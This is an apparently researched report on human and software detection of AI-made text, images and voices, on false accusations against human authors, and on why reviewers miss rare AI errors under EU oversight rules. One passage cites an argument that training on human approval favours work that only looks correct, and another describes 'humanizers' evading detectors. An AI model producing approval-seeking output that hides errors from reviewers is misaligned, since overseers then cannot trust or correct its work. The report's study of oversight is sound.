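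In Kramer and colleagues' third experiment, each celebrity picture appeared between two photographs labelled as real. People caught many more of the synthetic pictures than they had without these reference photographs, but they also rejected more of the real ones (38%, compared with 30%). The comparison helped them see differences and seems to have made them more likely to find those differences suspicious. Knowing the celebrity's face well helped people accept real photographs, but it did not help them catch synthetic ones when there were no reference photographs.

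The instructions could also have affected people's judgments. Kramer's participants knew that the task included a few obviously computer-generated images as attention checks. A polished synthetic face may look real next to badly distorted ones, much as people judged dots by comparison with other dots, but Kramer and colleagues did not test this.

Asking people directly whether a machine made something does not by itself bias them toward either answer. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), people read short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and rental sites. In three follow-up experiments, they judged 51.7% of the human-written descriptions and 51.6% of the ordinary AI-written ones to be human, so they couldn't tell the two apart and hardly favored either answer.

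Those people tended to agree with one another because they relied on the same clues, many of them misleading. They associated family topics and first-person wording with human authors, although neither was more common in human writing. They also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although humans made more of them. When the researchers selected AI texts that had the features people trusted, readers judged 65.7% of those texts to be human. Within a single study, then, changing which AI texts people saw made readers look more trusting. The texts came from language models of 2023 or earlier, but this reasoning does not depend on the models' age.

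People in the political-image study often rejected authentic images that conflicted with their political views. The base rate of AI images was the same for both parties, so it alone cannot explain why people's threshold for judging an image to be AI-generated changed with its content. People who scored high on open-minded thinking were better at identifying both real and AI images, while knowledge of generative AI mainly helped with the AI ones.

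The lean towards "AI" was modest relative to the share of images in the experiment that were AI-generated, which was 50%. For someone with a d′ of 1.27 who considers both mistakes equally bad, a c of −0.27 would be ideal if that share were about 59%. But the same lean would work badly on social media. *Synthetic politics*, a study of images that people shared on X in connection with the 2024 American presidential election, estimates that about 12% were AI-generated. If viewers there made mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment, roughly three in four of the images they called AI would be real.

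### Newer images are not always harder

Output from an older generator can be harder to detect than output from a newer one. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five image generators, before and after training. Before training, people who judged one face at a time were right 56% to 58% of the time when the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. They were right 88% to 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and 75% to 82% with the image generator in GPT-5, from 2025.

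Guo and colleagues attribute this to the flaws each generator leaves. StyleGAN2's mistakes tended to be small and local, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged with the skin. The newer generators made fewer of those mistakes, but many of their faces looked too perfect, which untrained people could notice at a glance.

Accuracy was 43% in Kramer's experiment and 75% to 82% in Guo's, although both studies took their real photographs of strangers from the same public collection and used image generators from OpenAI. Kramer and colleagues copied the style of particular photographs and then removed differences in brightness and blur, while Guo and colleagues used text prompts and left the images unaltered. Guo's participants also saw real and synthetic faces side by side in the same test, which may have taught them what to look for.

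An image generator's default style may therefore matter more than its age. But with ordinary editing software, a determined forger can take just a few minutes to do what Kramer and colleagues did. Everyday experience can also mislead people about their own skill, because someone who regularly recognises glossy, unedited AI portraits doesn't find out about the carefully matched ones they missed.

### Accuracy in recent studies

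Ramos's review covers 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers concluded that people could not reliably do better than chance at judging whether something was made by a machine. In six, with 916 participants in total, they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they took no clear position.

Results differed by medium. Some studies contributed more than one estimate, which gave 34 in all, and Ramos calculated a confidence interval for each.

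| Medium | Estimates of accuracy | Clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

The two successes with text involved the women who knew they might be talking to a chatbot and the readers of Hungarian stories, who identified the source 66% of the time. University teachers, admissions staff and reviewers of medical manuscripts mostly did little better than chance. But two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme were right at least 97% of the time, so some individuals or some kinds of text are exceptions.

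People therefore have almost no evidence for judging text, and their verdicts depend mostly on how common they assume machine-written text is. Voices still gave listeners some evidence, but skill with one medium may not help with another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, a 2026 study that tested the same people on both, found no significant relationship between their performance with faces and with voices.

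Ramos's count has limits. The search used one database, and Ramos screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. The intervals depend on the number of judges, so a study with two experts who got everything right does not count as clearly above chance. The evidence is also less recent than it looks, because researchers had to collect AI material months or years before publishing. Results can also vary widely by generator. In one of the image studies, people recognised 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev.

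More importantly, groups with accuracy near 50% can have very different thresholds for judging something to be machine-made, and a review of accuracy alone would not reveal the difference. Jakesch's readers were right about half the time and leaned neither way. Kramer's participants were right about celebrities 52% of the time, but judged most of the photographs to be real, whether they were real or synthetic. A third group could score the same by judging most of both kinds to be synthetic. That group would do the most harm to people with genuine work to show, although Jakesch's readers also mistook almost half of the human-written texts for AI.

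### Whether thresholds have changed over time

No study appears to have tracked people's thresholds as machine output became common. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as changing with new generators and people's growing exposure to AI images, but a single experiment cannot show how detection has changed over time.

The closest comparison over time comes incidentally from Kramer and colleagues' first experiment, which took its 96 real photographs from a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. Participants judged 51% of those photographs to be real on average in the earlier study, and 58% in Kramer's. If the spread of AI images had made people more suspicious of all faces, that figure should have fallen.

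The two studies are hard to compare because they used different participants and different synthetic faces, made with StyleGAN2 in the earlier study and ChatGPT in the later one. People may judge a real face differently depending on the fakes shown with it. Still, the real faces that people suspected of being fake in one study tended to be the ones they suspected in the other, with a correlation of 0.66.

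Changes within a single session are no easier to interpret. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth and colleagues report that readers' ratings of who wrote the fragments drifted down early in the session and then settled, which they take as a sign of learning. Lower ratings mean "more human" in that paper, so readers would have become less inclined to suspect a machine. But the scale is reversed in *Can Humans Tell?*, so it is unclear whether readers became less suspicious or more.

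Guo and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, retesting 342 of their participants five months after training. Accuracy had not declined significantly, which shows that people can retain the skill. But everyone in that group had received training, and half the faces were synthetic each time, so the result does not show what happens to an untrained person's threshold as the share of synthetic faces they see rises.

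## When human work is mistaken for machine output

In the political-image study described earlier, people recognised 81.81% of the AI images and wrongly called 35.86% of the real photographs AI. A photographer whose picture has been called AI needs a different figure, the probability that such a verdict is right. This predictive value depends on the base rate of AI images as well as on the judge.

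### How often an accusation is right

Bayes' rule gives the predictive value. If p is the base rate, H the share of machine-made items that the judge reports and F the share of human-made items that the judge reports,

predictive value = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The numerator represents correct accusations and the denominator represents all accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are AI-made. People with the error rates above would label about 41 of those 50 and 341 of the 950 real photographs as AI-made, so only 11% of their accusations would be right. If 24% of the images were AI-made, which is the estimated share for web pages in August 2026, 42% of accusations would be right. If 50% were AI-made, 70% would be right.

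That calculation keeps the threshold fixed. A judge who knows that machine output is becoming more common should accept weaker evidence that a given work is machine-made. The last two columns of this table describe a judge with the same d′ (1.27) who considers both mistakes equally bad and always uses the ideal threshold.

| Base rate | Accusations that are right, fixed threshold | Accusations that are right, ideal threshold | Human-made items accused, ideal threshold |
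|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 24% | 42% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| 75% | 87% | 83% | 59% |

As the base rate rises, the ideal judge's accusations become more reliable, yet the risk to any one human author grows from about 1 in 600 to more than half. Both can happen because the percentages have different denominators. Predictive value is a share of the accusations, while the author's risk is a share of the human-made work. The odds that an accusation is right are

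[p / (1 − p)] × (H / F)

Loosening the threshold lowers H/F, because the judge starts to accuse items that look more human. But the rising base rate increases p/(1 − p) by a larger factor, so the odds that an accusation is correct improve. A human author's risk of being falsely accused is F, which rises whenever the threshold loosens.

The deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues shows the same pattern in real people. When 20% of the videos were deepfakes, 46% of the accusations were right and people called 16% of the real videos fake. When 50% were deepfakes, those figures rose to 72% and 28%. In a thousand videos, false accusations would rise only from 128 to about 140, but there would be 500 real videos instead of 800.

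### Error rates of detection software

The same formula applies to software, whose false-alarm rates vary widely. Visokay and colleagues ran a free version of the Pangram detector on 1.3 million English-only web pages from before 2022. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of them, although they had set its threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. Pangram's paid product, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, or 0.01%. That is close to the 0.004% in Pangram's technical report, which *SnapJudge* (2026) cites.

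The next table combines these rates with the share of machine-written English text that each detector caught in a benchmark. The results are approximate because the benchmark's machine text comes mostly from models released around 2023, and the figure for Pangram 4 was calculated from its overlap with the free version.

| Judge | Machine-made caught | Human-made flagged | Right at 5% | Right at 24% | Right at 50% |
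|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, political images | 82% | 36% | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Free Pangram, bilingual pages | 72% | 28.5% | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| Free Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| Pangram 4 | 87% | 0.01% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

When the free detector flags a bilingual page, it is about as reliable as people who judge a political image to be machine-made. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of bilingual pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that rate, about three in five of the detector's flags would be wrong. Its mistakes clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates often triggered them.

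Error rates also vary with a page's length and the type of site, but in opposite directions for these two detectors. The free Pangram model wrongly flagged 5.9% of the longest English pages and 3.7% of the shortest. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, wrongly flagged 1.3% of the longest and 6.9% of the shortest. Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while the rates for Binoculars were 3.0% and 4.9%. A single published error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk that a particular text will be wrongly flagged.

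Small tests can also make detection software look safer than the evidence justifies. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged any of 200 human-written texts. That is a good result, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing overall would still have about a 5% chance of matching it.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The detector that flagged 100% had a cut-off so low that every manuscript exceeded it. A better cut-off might have made it useful, but a university that relied on the default setting would have accused every author.

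Much text is partly human and partly machine-made. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013–15. After a language model had lightly edited abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38%. These flags are correct if the rule being enforced bans all AI editing, but they could lead to false accusations if the rule allows authors to use AI to polish their English.

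### Non-native writers

Concern about biased detectors goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that detectors at the time wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. Some of those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine authorship, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

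Newer tests do not show a general bias against non-native writers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was released. They found no evidence of more false alarms for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. The original explanation for the bias, that non-native speakers write more predictably, may not hold in other languages either. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers.

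Style can still affect whether a detector flags human writing. Park and colleagues compared detector results for manuscripts before and after professional editing by native English speakers. Editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study had no comparison group of native authors, so it does not show that detectors disadvantage non-native writers overall.

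Autistic writers have raised a similar concern. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by probably autistic authors and 1.5% of other posts. But OpenAI released that detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current detectors.

### A literary prize

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing gave its $10,000 award to the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza for the short story "The Blue Fighter". According to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had marked all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

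The Caine Prize's organisers spent a month reviewing the case. Their statement, on the prize's *Press* page, describes interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also examined the metadata of four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stood. The organisers concluded that detection tools alone are not a reliable way to decide who wrote something. From 2027 they will require publishers and shortlisted writers to make declarations about AI use.

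Pangram 4's low error rate on web pages does not show that a flag on a literary short story is almost certainly right, because a story is a different kind of text. Even a very low error rate produces false accusations if people check enough work. At one mistake in 10,000, software would wrongly flag about ten of 100,000 human-written stories, and a prizewinner among those ten would attract far more attention than the 99,990 stories it cleared. Drafts and metadata help because they contain evidence of how the author worked that the finished text lacks.

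Suspicion of AI use can extend beyond the author. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a dispute over a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, in which critics also accused a judge of using AI for a promotional blurb. Pangram had labelled the blurb "AI-assisted", a weaker finding than "AI-generated".

Mutsaka reports that the Caine accusation led some people to ask whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors. One case is not enough evidence to tell. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, but they are a reason to measure who is falsely accused as well as how many people are.

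### Admissions essays and silent penalties

Many people who suspect AI use never make an accusation. Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to a master's programme from 2020 to 2025. From 2023, applicants had to confirm that they had not used generative AI. The admissions office did not screen essays with detection software or formally investigate suspected violations, but its staff could give lower marks to essays they suspected.

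To test this, the researchers gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified 67.8% as AI-written. The published figures imply that officers suspected about 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. In 2025, GPTZero classified 29% of the programme's essays as AI-written. If officers made mistakes at the same rates in that pool, slightly more than half of the essays they suspected would be human-written.

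The more strongly officers suspected AI, the lower they rated an essay's quality. Each one-point increase on the six-point suspicion scale was associated with a drop of about 0.12 points on a six-point quality scale, after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of the essay's quality. GPTZero's classification made no detectable difference to the ratings once they had accounted for the officers' suspicion. This suggests that human-written essays that seemed machine-made also lost marks, although officers may have noticed real weaknesses that the automated measure missed. Applicants who lost marks this way were not accused of using AI, so they had no occasion to show drafts as evidence that they had written the essays themselves.

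The software was much less likely to suspect human essays, but its error rate depended on which classifications counted as a flag. When Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence, it wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT's release. When they also counted "mixed" and less confident classifications, it wrongly flagged 5% to 7%.

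These rates are higher than the rates for single essays because each applicant submitted at least five. At the looser setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays in 2020 and at least one essay from 6.4% of applicants. If the mistakes were random, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay wrongly flagged. The two figures are close, which suggests that the mistakes were spread across many applicants rather than concentrated among a few whose writing style the detector tends to flag.

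### How authors respond

Writers who fear being accused of using AI may change how they write. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces about remote work and gave them all access to a chatbot. Twelve saw a warning that detection software would check their work. Then 251 human judges, recruited mainly through Reddit, compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and chose which was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

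The effect is small and fragile. Tabach's statistical test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces of writing. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.11%, which would not be statistically significant by the same test. Warned writers spent longer on the task and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but most people in both groups submitted text very close to its output. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who use AI and want to seem human than about authors who write without it.

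No writing style reliably protects an author from false accusations. In Park's study, professional editing led some detectors to score manuscripts as more human and others to score them as less human. Human readers also use misleading clues. Readers in Jakesch's study, for example, wrongly associated grammatical mistakes with AI.

If many authors avoid phrases associated with machine writing, those who keep using them could face more suspicion. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of machine-written texts and 10% of human-written ones, making it three times as common in machine writing. If half of the human authors who use it stop, it becomes six times as common in machine writing, and readers have more reason to suspect the authors who still use it. These numbers are invented, but the likelihood ratio rises whenever human use falls and machine use stays the same.

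People determined to deceive can often evade detectors by disguising AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after the researchers disguised them with a "humanizer". An author who has a language model tidy a paragraph and leaves the result as it is can therefore be more likely to be caught than someone who disguises a paper written entirely by AI.

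### The case for suspicion

Suspicion of AI use is often justified. In 2025, 56% of applicants to the master's programme submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence, despite the ban. The figure was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. If the software's false-alarm rate had stayed at its earlier average of 0.8%, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged applicants would have been flagged wrongly. Russell and colleagues found that newspapers also rarely disclose AI use.

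Failing to detect AI use also harms applicants who obey the ban. Isley and colleagues found that AI-written essays were better on average, especially in grammar, style and clarity, so a reader who never suspects anyone will reward those who broke the ban. In 2023 and 2024, the officers' suspicion seems to have outweighed this advantage. A typical applicant who used AI was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than a similar applicant who did not, although unmeasured differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

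## Finding rare errors in machine output

When AI makes fewer errors, people can become worse at finding the ones that remain. Reviewers who rarely see an error may need more evidence before they flag one and may stop looking sooner, as people do when they search for other rare targets.

Suppose an organisation replaces one AI system with another that is more accurate and much faster. The numbers are invented.

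| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Items with an error | 100 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Errors caught | 80 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Errors left | 20 | 80 |
| Errors left per 1,000 items | 20 | 8 |

The newer system makes errors a fifth as often, but the number that get past the reviewer rises from 20 to 80. If the reviewer had still caught 80% of errors, 40 would have been missed, so the extra volume of output doubled the number of missed errors and the weaker review doubled it again. To keep missed errors at 20, the reviewer would have to catch 90%.

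Someone who receives a single item is still better off, because its chance of containing an error falls from 2% to 0.8%. Even without review, the newer system would match the old rate of 2%. Better AI can therefore weaken review without making the average item worse. The harm is in the total number of errors, and in the misplaced confidence of anyone who thinks the reviewer still catches four in five errors.

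If the reviewer's d′ stays at 2, the drop from 80% to 60% means that the threshold, c, has risen from 0.16 to 0.75. The share of sound items the reviewer queries also falls, from 12% to 4%.

Careful checking also finds fewer errors per hour when errors are rare. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. At a 10% error rate, a reviewer finds about one error per hour. At 2%, finding one takes more than five hours. Reviewers with other work to do will be tempted to skim, and skimming lowers d′, much as stopping a search too soon does for baggage screeners.

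### Three reasons for missing an error

Reviewers can miss errors because the errors are rare, because their attention fades, or because they defer to the machine, and these causes can look alike. The effect of rarity, called the low-prevalence effect, should influence anyone who checks work with few errors, whether a person or a machine produced it. The vigilance decrement is a loss of attention over time, which makes people miss more the longer they keep watch. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and neglect evidence against it, and it can affect even the first item a person checks.

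*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on AI models that draws on research into human monitoring, notes that people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer and as the watch gets longer. It also describes automation complacency, in which people who monitor a reliable machine check it less as its failure rate drops. Complacency combines people's experience of rare failures with their belief that the machine is reliable.

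An experiment could separate these causes by varying each independently. Reviewers would check short summaries of documents, with errors planted in 20% of the summaries for one group and 2% for another. Half of each group would believe that a person wrote the summaries and half that an AI did, although the text would be identical. The experimenters would spread the errors evenly over a two-hour session and tell everyone the true error rate, since people who get neither that figure nor feedback may not become stricter.

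| Cause | Where reviewers should miss more errors |
|---|---|
| Rarity | In the 2% group, from early in the session, under both labels |
| Loss of attention | Late in the session, at both error rates |
| Deference | Under the AI label, at both error rates |
| Complacency | Mainly in the 2% group under the AI label |

Such an experiment would be expensive. A reviewer who reads 200 summaries at the lower error rate sees only four errors, so each group would need hundreds of people. The experimenters would also have to record how long reviewers spent on each summary and how many error-free ones they queried, to tell whether reviewers were worse at detecting errors or needed more evidence before querying a summary.

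Outside the laboratory, the errors change as well. As models improve, they probably stop making obvious mistakes first, leaving those that are harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns safety research done by AI agents, argues that machine mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that training on human approval favours work that looks correct to human judges. Such errors would lower d′, so a falling catch rate in a real workplace would not show, on its own, that reviewers had become stricter.

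### Reviewers miss many errors that are not rare

A large grading experiment isolates deference unusually well. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check one grade each. Every teacher saw a student's five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one.

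A teacher who left the overly harsh proposed grade unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers were 1.39 points off when the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labeled as an AI's, a difference of 14%, or 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. When the proposed grade was too generous, they were 1.93 points off with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

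The AI label had a modest effect, and only on the harsh grade, which teachers corrected less when they thought it came from an AI. Teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the generous grade led to larger errors than the harsh one under both labels. Each teacher saw only one item, so neither rarity nor tiredness can explain the label's effect.

The cause of the effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to a belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more capable than the AI in both scenarios. Teachers gave these ratings after settling on a grade, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of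 these groups were uncertain.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians submitted the faulty drafts unedited. Five of the 20 noticed that one draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

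Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They may be right, but their experiment could not test this explanation. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, so errors were not rare, and no other group saw a different share of errors or checked drafts written by a human. Deference or haste would produce the same result. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

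Experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. About a quarter of the judgments concerned a planted error. At that rate, an ideal judge who considered missing an error and rejecting a correct rating equally bad would have flagged even fewer ratings, with a c of about 1.0. Experts caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, which supports the worry about models whose remaining errors are small.

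People do not necessarily catch more errors when they can question the machine. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered, discussed the question with a language model from 2023, and then answered again. The experimenters had picked the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four, and people knew that it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, compared with 75% for the model alone.

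Talking to the model made people more confident in its answer even when that answer was wrong. The odds they assigned to the answer typically rose 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 people (38%) avoided the one wrong answer. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, would produce this result. A reviewer who already believes the AI is usually right may then treat the time spent checking as further evidence for that belief.

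*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 items on which an AI's confidence was low. The AI answered 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted those wrong answers more often than not. But the items were a selected subset, so participants had no particular reason to expect so many errors among them.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of fictional tissue samples. Those who received suggestions from a flawed AI made more errors than those who received none, even if they had been warned that the AI could be wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives, whereas the direction of the error did matter in the grading experiment.

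In the experiments that measured detection, people caught between a third and just under half of the errors. About a fifth to a quarter of the items contained errors, so rarity cannot be the main reason people missed so many. Research on rare targets predicts that reviewers will miss an even larger share when only 2% of items contain errors, but nobody in these experiments faced an error rate that low.

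### Changing how often the machine is wrong

To measure how rarity affects error detection, researchers have to vary the machine's error rate, as those studying aviation and other automation began doing decades ago. In the 1993 paper *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People were much worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant.

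So steadiness seems to matter as well as the error rate. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand. Nathan Bailey, in a dissertation at Old Dominion University, found that people trusted a system more as its reliability rose, and monitored it less well as their trust rose. These results fit complacency better than the low-prevalence effect alone. They may depend on people having other tasks that compete for their attention, as they did in the flight simulation and do in most offices.

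For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. He gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who put in more time and effort and, according to Harvard's D3 research institute, were less inclined to pick the recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people have less incentive to pay attention when the machine is better, so a very good machine can end up replacing human judgment when the employer hoped to add to it.

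This is the most direct evidence that better AI can lower the quality of the combined result. However, it predates 2025 and concerns predictions about candidates, which a reviewer cannot show to be wrong by pointing to a line. It also measures accuracy in choosing applicants rather than the share of errors caught.

Other experiments found weaker or more complicated effects. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with the more reliable adviser accepted correct advice more often than people with the less reliable one (93%, compared with 88%). The two groups rejected wrong advice about equally often, except when the adviser gave the fuller of two levels of explanation. In that case, people with the more reliable adviser rejected wrong advice less often.

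Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that online fact-checkers put less effort into checking when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua would expect. Yet the same people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), experimenters varied how many errors people saw and measured how much they would bid to use the AI, which is weak evidence of how well they detect errors. The paper cites an earlier finding that people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy more after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. If so, a model that no longer makes mistakes on easy tasks may seem more reliable than it is, and reviewers may check its output less carefully than its error rate warrants.

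The evidence is most limited for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because checking finished output misses some errors and an agent's mistakes can be harmful or irreversible. Reviewers would then have to watch for rare errors over long periods, and attention fades under those conditions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer and missed small errors with large consequences. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

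No published experiment seems to have varied how often reviewers see the same errors in AI-written code or agents' actions. The claim that these reviewers will become stricter as errors become rarer is therefore an inference from radiology, baggage screening and older automation. The inference is reasonable because the effect has appeared in so many kinds of material, but the size of the effect in AI work is unknown.

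### The law's reliance on human review

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Professor Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-authored the grading experiment, describes the usual reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act builds on a similar idea. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

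The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and grading students, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

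Under Article 14, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It doesn't mention rarity or loss of attention, or set a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation leaves the criteria for adequate supervision undefined. An organisation could appoint a competent person with a working stop button and still let most errors through.

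The problem would not show up in accuracy records. With the newer system in the opening example, the reviewer who caught 60% of the errors and queried 4% of the sound items would be right on 95% of items, while one who approved everything would be right on 98%.

### When reporting few errors is the right response

If a machine is rarely wrong, a reviewer should rarely report an error, and the ideal rule has a strict threshold for reporting one. A reviewer who kept querying sound work as often as before would waste other people's time and might introduce mistakes by "correcting" what was already right.

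The experiment by Recchia and colleagues supports this reply better than its title suggests. The published figures imply that people rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.60 and a c of about 0.62. Since a quarter of the answers were wrong, the best c would have been about 1.8 if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A person using that c would have accepted nearly every answer and scored slightly above the model's 75%. Judged by accuracy alone, people rejected the model's answers too often. They were probably worse at spotting its errors than the d′ implies, because in 20 of the 72 successful cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation.

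The reply works only if errors are rare in the work under review, and in some fields they are not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a researcher at the company Composo, cites a check of 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI scribes drafted from consultations. The check found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who relaxed because "AI is very accurate now" would be underestimating how often such notes contain errors.

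The reply also depends on reviewers reading the items. A strict reviewer who reads every item will still report a blatant error, but one who has stopped reading will miss blatant and subtle errors alike. Not reading is never a better use of the same time, whatever harm each kind of mistake does.

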